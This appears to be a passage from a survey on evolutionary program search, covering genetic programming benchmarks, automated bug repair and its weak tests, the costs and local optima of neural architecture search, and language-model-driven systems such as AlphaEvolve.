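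Sampling can have the opposite effect on tournaments. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when evolving formulas to fit data, tournaments kept much more variety if each generation used a tenth of the training cases. The results were about as good as those of a lexicase variant designed for continuous errors, and selection was much faster. On this kind of task, changing the training cases each generation may therefore provide much of the benefit of lexicase, although sampling brought little or no gain on the smallest problems.

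### A reachable improvement

These selection methods change which programs become parents, but they don't make a mutation any more likely to improve a given program. Leave crossover aside, and suppose a search divides its trials equally among K different programs. The chance that a trial produces a new best program is then

p = (p₁ + … + p_K)/K,

where pᵢ is the chance for a single change to program i. Suppose that only one program out of 100 has any chance, and that its chance is one in a thousand. A population that has lost this program is stuck, while one that still has all 100 needs 100,000 trials on average. But if this program is also the current best, a population made up entirely of its copies would need only 1,000. Variety can therefore turn a stuck search into a slow one, but it can also slow down a search that wasn't stuck. If every pᵢ is close to zero, variety achieves almost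 nothing.

Experiments with simulated robots whose bodies and controllers evolved together illustrate this limit. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) reports that 62 of the best robots from MAP-Elites runs had bodies that were local optima, compared with 22 and 43 for two other methods. The variety in the archive may have helped MAP-Elites reach nearby local optima, but it didn't reliably help the search escape them. The other final robots were one change away from a better body, but they were probably stuck too, because a better body may need a different controller at the same time.

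Variety is also a poor predictor of success when a language model writes the changes. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that models that frequently made small improvements did better, while models that proposed more novel solutions did not.

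## How large a program genetic programming has found

Despite these obstacles, GP has produced results that engineers have used. In 2010 Koza counted at least 76 "human-competitive" results, meaning that they had, for example, matched a patented invention or deserved publication in their own right. Most were designs or formulas rather than ordinary software, and people had always done part of the work beforehand.

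Koza's team evolved electrical circuits, including filters that reproduced designs from decades-old patents. Each evolved program was a set of instructions for building a circuit. People supplied a small starting circuit, a list of components, the behaviour they wanted and a simulator that predicted how each circuit would behave.

In 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas that Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden had evolved. The evolved program was a short list of instructions for extending and turning a wire, and a simulator scored the resulting shape. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the team changed the scoring and had a new design within about a month.

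Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recovered equations of motion for a double pendulum from recordings of its movement. Such formulas are short, and people choose the variables and operations the search can use. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer later argued that Schmidt and Lipson had also built some of the physics into the score used to rank candidate formulas.

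Later work evolves changes to software that already runs. Langdon and Mark Harman sped up Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program that matches DNA fragments to a genome, about 70-fold on average by changing a handful of lines. Yuan and Banzhaf (2017) explain in *ARJA* that genetic programming could only produce programs of limited size from scratch, so for decades researchers used it mainly for tasks where a single formula was enough.

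### Small programs from examples

*General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) presents PSB1, a set of 29 tasks from introductory courses for testing GP on ordinary programming, such as counting the odd numbers in a list and translating words into pig Latin. The search uses only examples of inputs and correct outputs. A run succeeds if it finds a program that gets all of these right, along with a larger set of examples not used in the search.

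Helmuth and Spector used PushGP, which evolves programs in Push, a stack-based language designed for the purpose. A run tried up to 300,000 programs, usually as 300 generations of 1,000. In 100 runs per task, PushGP solved 22 of the 29 tasks with lexicase selection, which compares programs one test at a time, and 13 with tournaments. Helmuth and Spector then stripped out instructions that made no difference. Grouping the tasks by the shortest solution that remained gives these averages for lexicase:

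| Shortest solution found | Tasks | Average share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4–10 instructions | 11 | 47% |
| 11–20 instructions | 7 | 7% |
| 21–52 instructions | 4 | 3% |
| None | 7 | 0% |

These programs are very short, but blind search would struggle to find even some of the shortest. One task is to print the sum of a whole number and a decimal. The shortest solution has five instructions, and Helmuth and Spector calculate that there are over seven billion programs of that length. PushGP succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, each trying at most 200,000 programs. This isn't quite a test against random search, because many different programs may be correct.

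The longest solution, with 52 instructions, turns a student's mark into a letter grade using four thresholds. There are about 10¹⁰⁶ sequences of that length, but PushGP succeeded in four runs out of 100. Counting the odd numbers in a list takes only seven instructions, and eight runs succeeded. This is probably because a grading program can improve one grade at a time, while a counting program needs a loop, a test for oddness and a running total to work together before it is much use. Length therefore matters less than how much code has to be right before the score rises.

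*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) found 89 papers that cited the suite or its technical report. By then, GP systems had between them solved all but three of the tasks. One of the three was to count the steps in a Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. The first known solutions to this task came from a form of hill climbing that sometimes accepts worse programs.

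A harder suite, PSB2, followed in 2021, with 25 tasks from programming websites and university courses. It excludes tasks that PushGP already solved in more than 60% of runs, so the results understate what GP can do on small tasks in general. The recommended budget is 60 million program executions per run, enough for 300 generations of 1,000 programs, each tested on 200 examples. Down-sampling to a quarter of the examples allows 1,200 generations, or 1.2 million programs, within the same budget.

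Standard lexicase solved 13 of the 25 tasks and down-sampled lexicase solved 17, where "solved" again means at least one success in 100 runs. On average, about 10% of the standard runs succeeded. The shortest solutions had between 9 and 33 instructions. A standard run that used all 300 generations took about 8 to 64 hours, depending on the task.

### Comparison with language models

Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021), in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, compared published GP results with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model. Copilot solved 24 of the PSB1 tasks, and the two best kinds of GP solved 25 each. On PSB2, Copilot solved 15 and GP solved 17. But the conditions were very different. Copilot received an English description of each task and could solve it with its first suggestion or any of up to ten alternatives. GP received examples, and a task counted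 as solved if any run in the literature had succeeded. Sobania and colleagues concluded that GP wasn't ready to help working programmers, because it needed many examples with known answers, took too long and often produced bloated, hard-to-read code.

Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, made a closer comparison on PSB2. They ran PushGP with down-sampled lexicase 100 times per task, and gave the language model GPT-4o 100 separate attempts at each task under each of three conditions. The model saw 200 examples, a description or both, and wrote one Python function per attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on some of the tasks, with averages over all 25:

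| Task | PushGP, examples | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel Cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Middle Character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Camel Case | 1 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Twitter | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Snow Day | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, all 25 tasks | 18 | 23 | 44 | 54 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

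PushGP and GPT-4o with both kinds of information solved 23 tasks between them. Each solved about the same number, but GPT-4o with both kinds succeeded three times as often per attempt. It also wrote one program per attempt, while a PushGP run could try 1.2 million. But training GPT-4o took far more computation than any GP run, and Hernandez and colleagues didn't try to equalise the computation used.

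Given only examples, PushGP and GPT-4o had similar averages but did well on different tasks. Fuel Cost divides each number in a list by three, rounds down, subtracts two and adds up the results. PushGP often found this arithmetic, while GPT-4o rarely inferred it from the examples. Camel Case turns "camel-case" into "camelCase", a convention that would have appeared many times in GPT-4o's training data. When Hernandez and colleagues cut the number of examples from 200 to 50, PushGP solved 14 tasks instead of 17, but GPT-4o solved as many as before whenever it had a description of the task.

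PushGP did significantly better than GPT-4o with both kinds of information on only two tasks, Twitter and Snow Day. Both came from university homework that wasn't online, so GPT-4o may have benefited on other tasks from seeing solutions in training. But some of GPT-4o's failures were probably caused by the prompts or the strict checking of outputs. The description of Twitter lists the exact messages to return and when to return them, yet every attempt based on the description alone failed. GPT-4o also never solved Vector Distance, which asks for the ordinary distance between two points, although the older Copilot had solved it.

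This experiment used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is now an old model. Language models were already improving quickly on these tasks. Hernandez and colleagues cite a later test in which Copilot solved 20 of the PSB2 tasks, up from 15. Current models routinely write programs far longer than any PSB2 solution, so the near tie in tasks solved no longer describes the gap between GP and language models.

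### Program repair and random search

GenProg, which repairs bugs in C programs, applied GP to much larger software. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looks back on its development. People supply the faulty program, tests it should still pass and at least one test that exposes the bug. Each candidate is a list of edits that delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the program. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs, at about $8 each. One of the programs, the PHP interpreter, had over a million lines.

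In 2014 Qi, Mao and colleagues replaced GenProg's evolutionary search with random search in a tool they named RSRepair. It needed fewer trial repairs and test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 bugs. They recommended that anyone proposing a repair method based on an optimisation algorithm compare it with random search.

A year later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Of GenProg's 414 repairs, 304 gave wrong outputs on the tests meant to validate them. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. Of the 110 repairs that passed, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, and some of the deletions opened security holes. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 105 bugs. Kali, a much simpler tool that Qi, Long and colleagues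 wrote only to remove functionality, correctly repaired three.

They also fixed the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad repairs and ran GenProg again. After a second round of this, GenProg produced no repairs. One possible reason is that few of the edits GenProg could make were correct repairs. Another is that most of the bugs made only one test fail. A partial repair still fails that test, so it scores no higher than the original program, and the search is on a plateau.

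Defenders of GenProg reply that deleting code can be useful. Le Goues and colleagues describe a repair that closed a security hole in a web server by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past requests to the server, the share of PHP requests with a changed response was not significantly different from zero. Such a repair may be a good emergency measure, but it doesn't show that GP can write new code.

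If one deletion is enough to pass the tests, evolution has little to build on, so the 2014 comparison says little about harder repairs. Yuan and Banzhaf therefore planted 13 bugs in a Java library that Kali couldn't get past the tests. Eleven of the bugs required changes in two or three places. They compared their own evolutionary system, ARJA, with a random search over the same kinds of edits, giving each 30 runs per bug and about 2,000 trials per run. The total successes were:

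| Places to change | Bugs | Evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 47 of 60 runs | 29 of 60 |
| 2 | 7 | 159 of 210 | 11 of 210 |
| 3 | 4 | 86 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Evolution was better on 12 of the 13 bugs, and its advantage grew with the number of changes needed. GenProg also beat RSRepair on the bugs that needed several changes. This is good evidence that selection can accumulate partial repairs. But the conditions were favourable. The code for every repair existed elsewhere in the library, the system could identify all the faulty places, and each bug made between two and eight tests fail, so a partial repair could get credit for passing some of them. ARJA found repairs that passed the tests for 59 of 224 real bugs, and at least 18 of those were correct.

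These repairs are also tiny. Le Goues and colleagues say that GenProg usually changes one or two lines, which is often enough because most bugs are small and the code for a fix tends to exist already. A search can therefore improve a million-line program even if it can't write more than a few lines.

### Why nobody has evolved an operating system

Existing measurements of how effort grows with program size are rough. *The impacts of techniques, programs and tests on automated program repair* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that repair tools did worse on larger programs. The PSB1 results show success falling as solutions get longer, but they can't give a reliable growth rate because only four tasks had solutions of more than 20 instructions and the unsolved tasks have no known length.

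As with bit strings, how fast the number of trials grows with program length depends on whether the score rewards partial progress. PSB2 tasks have roughly 80 to 180 instructions to choose from, so if a piece of code doesn't raise the score until it is complete, each additional instruction in it multiplies the number of possibilities by about 100. If each part of a program raises the score separately, a program twice as long takes only about twice as many trials.

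Suppose someone divided a database into 10,000 functions, each as hard to find as the grading program. If four in 100 runs succeed and each run tries 300,000 programs, finding one function would take about 7.5 million trials, and finding all of them would take about 75 billion. At a tenth of a second per trial, about the fastest rate in the first PSB2 experiments, the search would be possible but slow and wasteful, keeping 1,000 machines busy for about three months.

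But someone would first have to decide what the 10,000 functions were and write examples of correct behaviour for each, which is much of the work of designing a database. Functions that depend on each other would also have to work together. If nobody divided the database into functions, a search starting from random programs would need a score that is higher for a slightly better beginning of a database than for a slightly worse one. Ordinary tests can't provide this, because nearly all of them fail until much of the system works.

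Evaluation also gets slower as the software grows. Yuan and Banzhaf measured 210 seconds for one full run of a Java mathematics library's tests. At that rate, the 1.2 million trials of a single PSB2 run would take one machine eight years. They cut the testing time to 3.4 seconds by running only the tests that their edits could affect. That works for repairing a few suspicious lines, but a search that writes a whole system could affect almost any test.

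## Neural architecture search: what makes it expensive and whether local optima matter

In neural architecture search, each trial usually requires training a network. Researchers measure the computation in GPU-hours, or hours of work by one graphics processor. Most of the searches described here used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

### The cost of one candidate

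The search that made the field popular didn't use evolution. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network called a controller to write descriptions of other networks, one choice at a time. A computer built each network, trained it for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The controller received a reward R based on that accuracy and adjusted its own parameters θ in the direction

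(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (Rₖ − b).

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, aₜ is the t-th choice made for network k, and b is a running average of past results. The update makes choices more likely if they led to networks with better results than this average. The controller learns by gradients, but each trained network contributes only one number.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, used the same approach to design small blocks, or cells, which they then stacked to make a full network. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for the same kind of cells by evolution. The costs were:

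| Search | Networks trained | GPUs | Days | Total GPU-hours | GPU-hours per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 | 28 | 537,600 | 42 |
| Zoph and colleagues | 20,000 | 500 | 4 | 48,000 | 2.4 |
| Real and colleagues | 20,000 | 450 | 7 | 75,600 | 3.8 |

The figure of 28 days comes from Zoph and colleagues, who mistakenly give the total as 22,400 GPU-hours instead of GPU-days. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives the duration as two weeks, which would halve the compute to 21 GPU-hours per network. The GPUs also differed in speed, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

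None of these searches tried many candidates by the standards of GP, where a single run can try over a million. They needed a lot of compute because each trial did. The compute used per network fell after 2016, mainly because later searches trained small versions of each design and enlarged only the best ones.

### Regularized evolution

In the experiments by Real and colleagues, each cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each and adds the outputs. The operations are mostly convolutions and ways of averaging or shrinking an image. A design has two cells, so there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to specify a design, although many of them describe equivalent networks.

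Regularized evolution searches this space as follows:

1. Train 100 random designs to form the population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and make the most accurate one the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, either to an operation or to the source of its input. In 5% of cases, change nothing.
4. Train the copy for 25 passes through the data and add it to the population.
5. Delete the oldest network, however accurate it is, and return to step 2.

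The last step is new. Ordinary tournament selection deletes the worst of the networks drawn, so a high-scoring network can stay in the population for the whole run. But training is partly random, and some networks score well by luck. With the numbers above, the top-scoring network has a 22% chance of being among the 25 drawn, so a lucky one could be the parent of about a fifth of all new networks until another scored higher. Regularized evolution removes it after 100 rounds, by which time it has had at most about 22 children. Its design can last longer only if unchanged copies also train well.

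Real and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise in the scores, and deleting the oldest candidate did work better there. It also tended to help in small experiments on real images.

They then ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same training code. The 15 runs took over a million GPU-hours, or about 130 years on one GPU. Evolution reached half of its final accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took, but the two ended up about equally accurate. Both beat random search. The best evolved design had a 3.34% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for the best earlier design of similar size found by reinforcement learning.

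### Cheaper scores and their errors

The simplest way to cut the cost is to train each candidate for less time. This is risky because the networks that do best early on may not do best in the end. NAS-Bench-101, a public table of results for about 423,000 designs, makes it possible to measure the error, since it records each design's accuracy after 4, 12, 36 and 108 passes through the data. Huang and Li (2023), in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*, compared the rankings after shorter training with the ranking after 108 passes. The last column follows from their overlap figures:

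| Passes through the data | Saving | Rank correlation with full training | Share of the true top 10% that a short run also puts in its top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 times | 0.90 | 78% |
| 12 | 9 times | 0.66 | 48% |
| 4 | 27 times | 0.50 | 28% |

Short training can therefore weed out bad designs, but it is poor at choosing among the good ones. Early stopping gives more training to the designs that look promising. For example, a search could train 81 designs for 4 passes, continue the best 27 to 12 passes, the best 9 to 36 and the best 3 to 108. That takes 972 passes, a ninth of the 8,748 needed to train all 81 designs for 108 passes. However, the first cut may eliminate a good design that learns slowly.

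Weight sharing saves far more computation. In 2018 Hieu Pham and colleagues introduced ENAS, which trains a single large network that contains every candidate. The search scores a candidate by switching off the rest of the network, without training the candidate separately. ENAS needed less than 16 hours on one GPU. But the candidates share weights, so a candidate's score depends partly on how well it works with weights trained for others. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) found that this distorted the ranking so badly that it no longer reflected how good the candidates were.

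DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu and colleagues also introduced in 2018, turns the choice of design into a problem that gradients can solve. Each connection in the network computes a weighted mixture of all the allowed operations:

output = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] · o(x),

where x is the input and αₒ is an adjustable number for operation o. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's weights on one set of images and the α values on another. It then keeps the strongest operation on each connection and discards the others. A search takes a few GPU-days or less.

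The error arises in that last step, because an operation that is useful in a mixture may be useless by itself. On NAS-Bench-201, a smaller table of 15,625 designs, Xuanyi Dong and Yi Yang reported in 2020 that DARTS chose a design with 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while random search found designs with about 93.7%. DARTS had filled the cell with connections that pass their input on unchanged. These help a large mixture train quickly but do no processing themselves.

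Tables such as NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 let researchers look up a design's accuracy instead of training it, so they can repeat a search hundreds of times on a laptop. Searching for a design for a new task still takes as much computation as before. Google used over 100 years of processor time to build NAS-Bench-101, which covers only small image classifiers. The stored accuracies are noisy because they come from only a few training runs per design. A method that does best on a small table may also do badly in a larger space.

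### The disputed carbon estimate

The best-known estimate of the carbon emissions from architecture search is too high by a factor of nearly 90. In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google used evolution to improve the Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and called the result the Evolved Transformer. Later that year, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that the search would have emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

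Their calculation started from the 979 million training steps that So and colleagues had reported. A large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight GPUs, so the whole search would have taken

979,000,000 / 300,000 × 84 ≈ 274,000 hours

on the same eight GPUs. But the search had used much smaller models, whose steps needed far less computation. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Evolved Transformer, put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. They attributed a factor of 18.7 to the smaller models and a factor of nearly five to Google's more efficient processors and data centres.

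The corrected figure is much more reliable because Patterson and colleagues had access to Google's records, while Strubell and colleagues had to rely on published information. However, it applies only to this search. The mistake shows that the amount of computation a search needs depends heavily on the size of the models it trains.

### Do architecture searches get stuck?

In the 2017 image-classifier experiment by Real and colleagues, some populations stopped improving at lower accuracies than others. One cause was that each child, to save training time, inherited its parent's weights wherever the layers still matched. A mediocre design that had inherited a lot of training could therefore beat a better design that had received less, and then take over the population. Inheritance still helped overall, with runs averaging 94.1% accuracy, compared with 92.2% for a run without it.

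Real and colleagues therefore tried resetting all the weights in populations that had stalled. Accuracy fell at first, but across ten experiments, three resets in a row tended to improve the final result. Some of the local optima therefore came from how the search scored designs, and fairer scores removed them. Making five mutations at a time instead of one freed eight of ten trapped populations, but slowly.

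White, Nolen and Savani studied the effect of scoring errors more directly in *Local Search is State of the Art for NAS Benchmarks* (2020). Their local search trains every neighbour of the current design, moves to the best one and stops when no neighbour is better. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, it found the best of the 15,625 designs after training 127 on average. Random search would need about 7,800.

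A design in NAS-Bench-201 has six connections with five possible operations each, so it has 24 neighbours. If accuracies were completely random, each design would have a 1/25 chance of beating all its neighbours, and about 625 of the 15,625 designs would be local optima. White and colleagues found only 55 with the usual noise in the scores, and 21 when they reduced the noise. The share of starting points that led to the best design rose from 6.71% to 47.4%. Noise creates false local optima because a lucky training run can make a design appear better than all its neighbours. But on a third set of images, every search method did worse after the noise was reduced.

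The size of the search space also seemed to matter. White and colleagues at first found that local search did worse than random search in the DARTS space, which has about 10¹⁸ designs. Local search later gave competitive results there when they used NAS-Bench-301, which predicts a design's accuracy from a sample of trained designs. These predictions are probably smoother than real training results, so a search may get stuck more easily in practice than it did in the later experiments.

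Huang and Li mapped the local optima of NAS-Bench-101 as a network, using about 359,000 of its designs. Two designs were neighbours if they differed by one connection or one operation. They found 5,908 local optima, about one for every 61 designs. A local search from a random start had about a 50% chance of ending at an optimum with more than 94.3% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy of 98.58% of the designs. The search took only three steps on average.

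Most optima were also easy to leave. After two random changes and another climb, the search ended at a different optimum more than half the time. But when it started from one of the better optima, it seldom found an improvement. Plateaus were less of a problem than in GP. Only about 7.5% of single changes altered accuracy by less than 0.1%, although the landscape became flatter near the best design.

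These results suggest that getting stuck does little harm in this space, but they don't show that local search is efficient. If 1.42% of designs exceed 94.3% accuracy, then 49 random draws have a 50% chance of including one. A local search has to train between about 10 and 30 neighbours at each step, so three steps and a final check take roughly 40 to 120 trials. Random search can therefore reach this accuracy with as few trials or fewer. Local search is mainly useful for finding rarer designs.

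### Random search as a rival

Random search had already proved competitive with more elaborate methods. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) combined it with early stopping and gave it about as much computation as DARTS. One test was to design a language model for Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Random search reached 56.4, almost the same as the 56.3 that Pham and colleagues had published for ENAS, which Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce with the original design and code. Random search with weight sharing did better still.

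Yu and colleagues found that the designs leading search methods chose were, on average, no better than designs picked at random from the same spaces. Antoine Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020), which tested eight methods on five image datasets. They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, which averaged about 97% accuracy with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point. How they trained a network often affected its accuracy more than which design they chose.

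By contrast, evolution beat random search in all the large comparisons by Real and colleagues. But each of those runs trained 20,000 networks, and the gains were small in absolute terms. If nearly every design is good, a search needs many precise measurements to find one that is slightly better.

### Why the spaces are forgiving

Random designs do well in these spaces because people have already removed most of the bad ones. Zoph and colleagues, for example, fixed how the cells fit together and when the network shrinks the image, and chose the operations from those common in successful networks. They found that random search in this space was only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, and concluded that the space was well constructed. In the earlier experiments by Zoph and Le, the controller designed a component of a language model from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions,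 and it beat random search by a much larger margin.

The 2017 experiment by Real and colleagues searched a less restricted space, where networks could have any number of layers. When they disabled selection, so that networks reproduced and died at random, the best accuracy was 87.3%, compared with an average of 94.1% for evolution. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection because the random search, though it ran for the same time, produced mostly small networks and used about 1/450 as many arithmetic operations.

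Evolution also missed better designs in that space. The best evolved network was 94.6% accurate, while Wide ResNet, a human design that the mutations could in principle have produced, was 96.0% accurate. The comparison isn't exact, because Wide ResNet was much larger and had its own training procedure, but it shows that the search hadn't found the most accurate network in the space.

Restricting the search space also limits what the search can find. A search that can only rearrange convolutions and image-shrinking operations can't invent the attention mechanism of the Transformer, however long it runs. The people who choose the operations decide which inventions are possible. The ease of searching these spaces is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to search for a new kind of network.

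### Starting from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of these restrictions. It used regularized evolution to search for whole learning algorithms, written as short programs of basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. Each program had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from each example. None of the operations was specific to machine learning, so even neural networks had to be evolved from scratch.

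The researchers reported that an accurate algorithm could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidate programs, whereas almost any random design in the DARTS space works well. Evolution's advantage over random search was larger on harder tasks, where good programs were rarer, much as it had been larger in program repair when bugs needed more changes.

The search was possible only because each trial took so little compute. The programs learned small, simplified image tasks, and one processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 of them a second. At that rate, a trillion trials take between 3 and 16 years on one core, or less than a day on 10,000 cores. At 3.8 GPU-hours per trial, a trillion trials would take over 400 million years on one GPU.

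Evolution rediscovered linear models, small neural networks and training by gradients. It also found useful refinements, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The best evolved algorithm was about 84.1% accurate at telling two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, compared with 82.2% for a simple human-designed two-layer network. These are real discoveries from very little starting knowledge, but researchers had known most of the techniques for decades. People had also chosen the three-part structure, the operations and the tasks.

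### Architecture search by language models

A language model can propose changes to a network's code without a fixed list of operations, and it was trained on text about many successful designs. In *EvoPrompting* (2023), Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So used a language model to write new networks from the code of good earlier ones. On a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate standard algorithms, such as sorting, the evolved designs beat the previous best network on 21 of 30 tasks.

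Larger searches followed in 2025. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language-model agents that propose, program and test faster alternatives to the Transformer's attention mechanism. The system ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours, and the paper reports that 106 of the resulting designs beat strong human ones. Each experiment took about 11 GPU-hours, no less than a trial in the searches of 2017 and 2018. The system saved computation by testing fewer candidates and by starting with very small models.

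The number 106 is less impressive than it sounds. When a search tests well over a thousand variations on a good design, some will score higher by chance. The models were also far smaller than those in commercial use, and they were compared with human designs, which doesn't show what a simpler search could have found with the same 20,000 GPU-hours.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents a similar system, Genesys, which combines language models with a form of GP. It tested designs with 14 million to 350 million parameters, trying fewer candidates at each larger size. Of 1,162 new designs, 1,062 completed training and testing, and the best beat well-known networks on six of nine benchmarks. Much of the benefit came from avoiding broken code, because building designs from separate pieces of code produced valid designs about 86 percentage points more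 often than asking a model to write the whole design at once.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent edit the program that trains a small language model, including the model's design and the training settings. Each trial was a five-minute training run. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, these changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Improvements found in short runs on a small model therefore carried over to a longer run on a larger one, which isn't guaranteed.

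Fabio Ferreira and colleagues (2026) used Karpathy's program to compare language models with older automatic tuning methods. When every method could change only a fixed list of settings, the older methods did better. An agent that could edit the code freely came much closer to matching them, even though it used a fairly small model. As with earlier architecture searches, the result depended heavily on what the search could change.

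## Language models as the source of variation

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a large language model (LLM) writes the changed programs, replacing GP's random mutation and crossover. The rest of the loop can stay the same. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes a form of GP in which an LLM performs the usual operators in response to prompts. For mutation, the prompt contains one program and asks for a changed version. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) puts several parents in the prompt and treats the model's continuation as their child.

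Language models mainly change p, the chance that a new candidate beats the best so far. A model trained on human code usually writes programs that run. It can use standard algorithms and libraries that a GP user would have to supply, and draw on a description of the task. It can also change many lines at once. For example, a program that counts the odd numbers in a list needs a loop, a test for oddness and a running total. GP rarely managed to combine these, but a language model can write all three in one step.

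A language model tends to make related changes together, which matters most at a fitness valley, where making only some of the needed changes lowers fitness. Suppose a program needs five corrections. If random mutation has an independent one in 20 chance of making each, it will make all five together about once in 3.2 million trials. If a model starts on the right repair once in ten attempts and completes half of those, it will make all five about once in 20 attempts.

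Each trial also costs more, because a large neural network has to write the edit. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of 180 edits by inexpensive models in OpenEvolve, an open-source system of this kind, cost between $0.48 and $3.06, or about 0.3 to 1.7 cents per edit. At one cent each, the 1.2 million trials of a single GP run on the PSB2 programming tasks would cost $12,000. A language model therefore pays off only if it raises p by a larger factor than it raises the cost of a trial, which is easiest when scoring a candidate is already expensive.

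### From bug repair to AlphaEvolve

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model could make several related changes in one edit. The model had 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on changes programmers had made to files on GitHub, along with their notes on each change. The researchers planted up to five bugs in a program that computed the parity of four bits. The first four bugs each gave one input the wrong name, and the fifth made the program divide by three instead of two.

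Genetic programming's chance of fixing every bug in one mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 mutations fixed all five. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, was added.

The comparison favoured the model because its prompt included the note "Fixed bugs" and a comment in the code explained what the function should do. GP can't use either. The four wrong names were also one mistake made four times, but many changes to real software are like this. For example, renaming a variable means editing every line that uses it.

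Lehman and colleagues then used the model as the mutation operator in MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. The model edited Python programs that describe Sodaracers, simulated two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs. Each run started from a simple handwritten program and tried 1,024,000 edits. Runs from most starting programs filled nearly all 1,728 cells of the archive. Lehman and colleagues also trained the model further on edits that had been accepted into the archive, which can't be done with standard GP mutation, and this greatly improved later runs.

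In 2024 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which found new constructions in combinatorics and a new rule for packing items into bins. The company's next system, AlphaEvolve, followed in 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
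| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors in parallel |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Better results |

AlphaEvolve works as follows:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result.
2. The system picks a parent from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
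3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
4. A language model writes replacements for particular passages of the parent.
5. The system runs and scores the new program, stores it in the database and returns to step 2.

The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with islands, so the selection method largely comes from earlier evolutionary search. A fast model writes most of the edits, and a stronger one makes occasional suggestions. The system can run increasingly hard tests on each candidate, stopping if it fails an early one.

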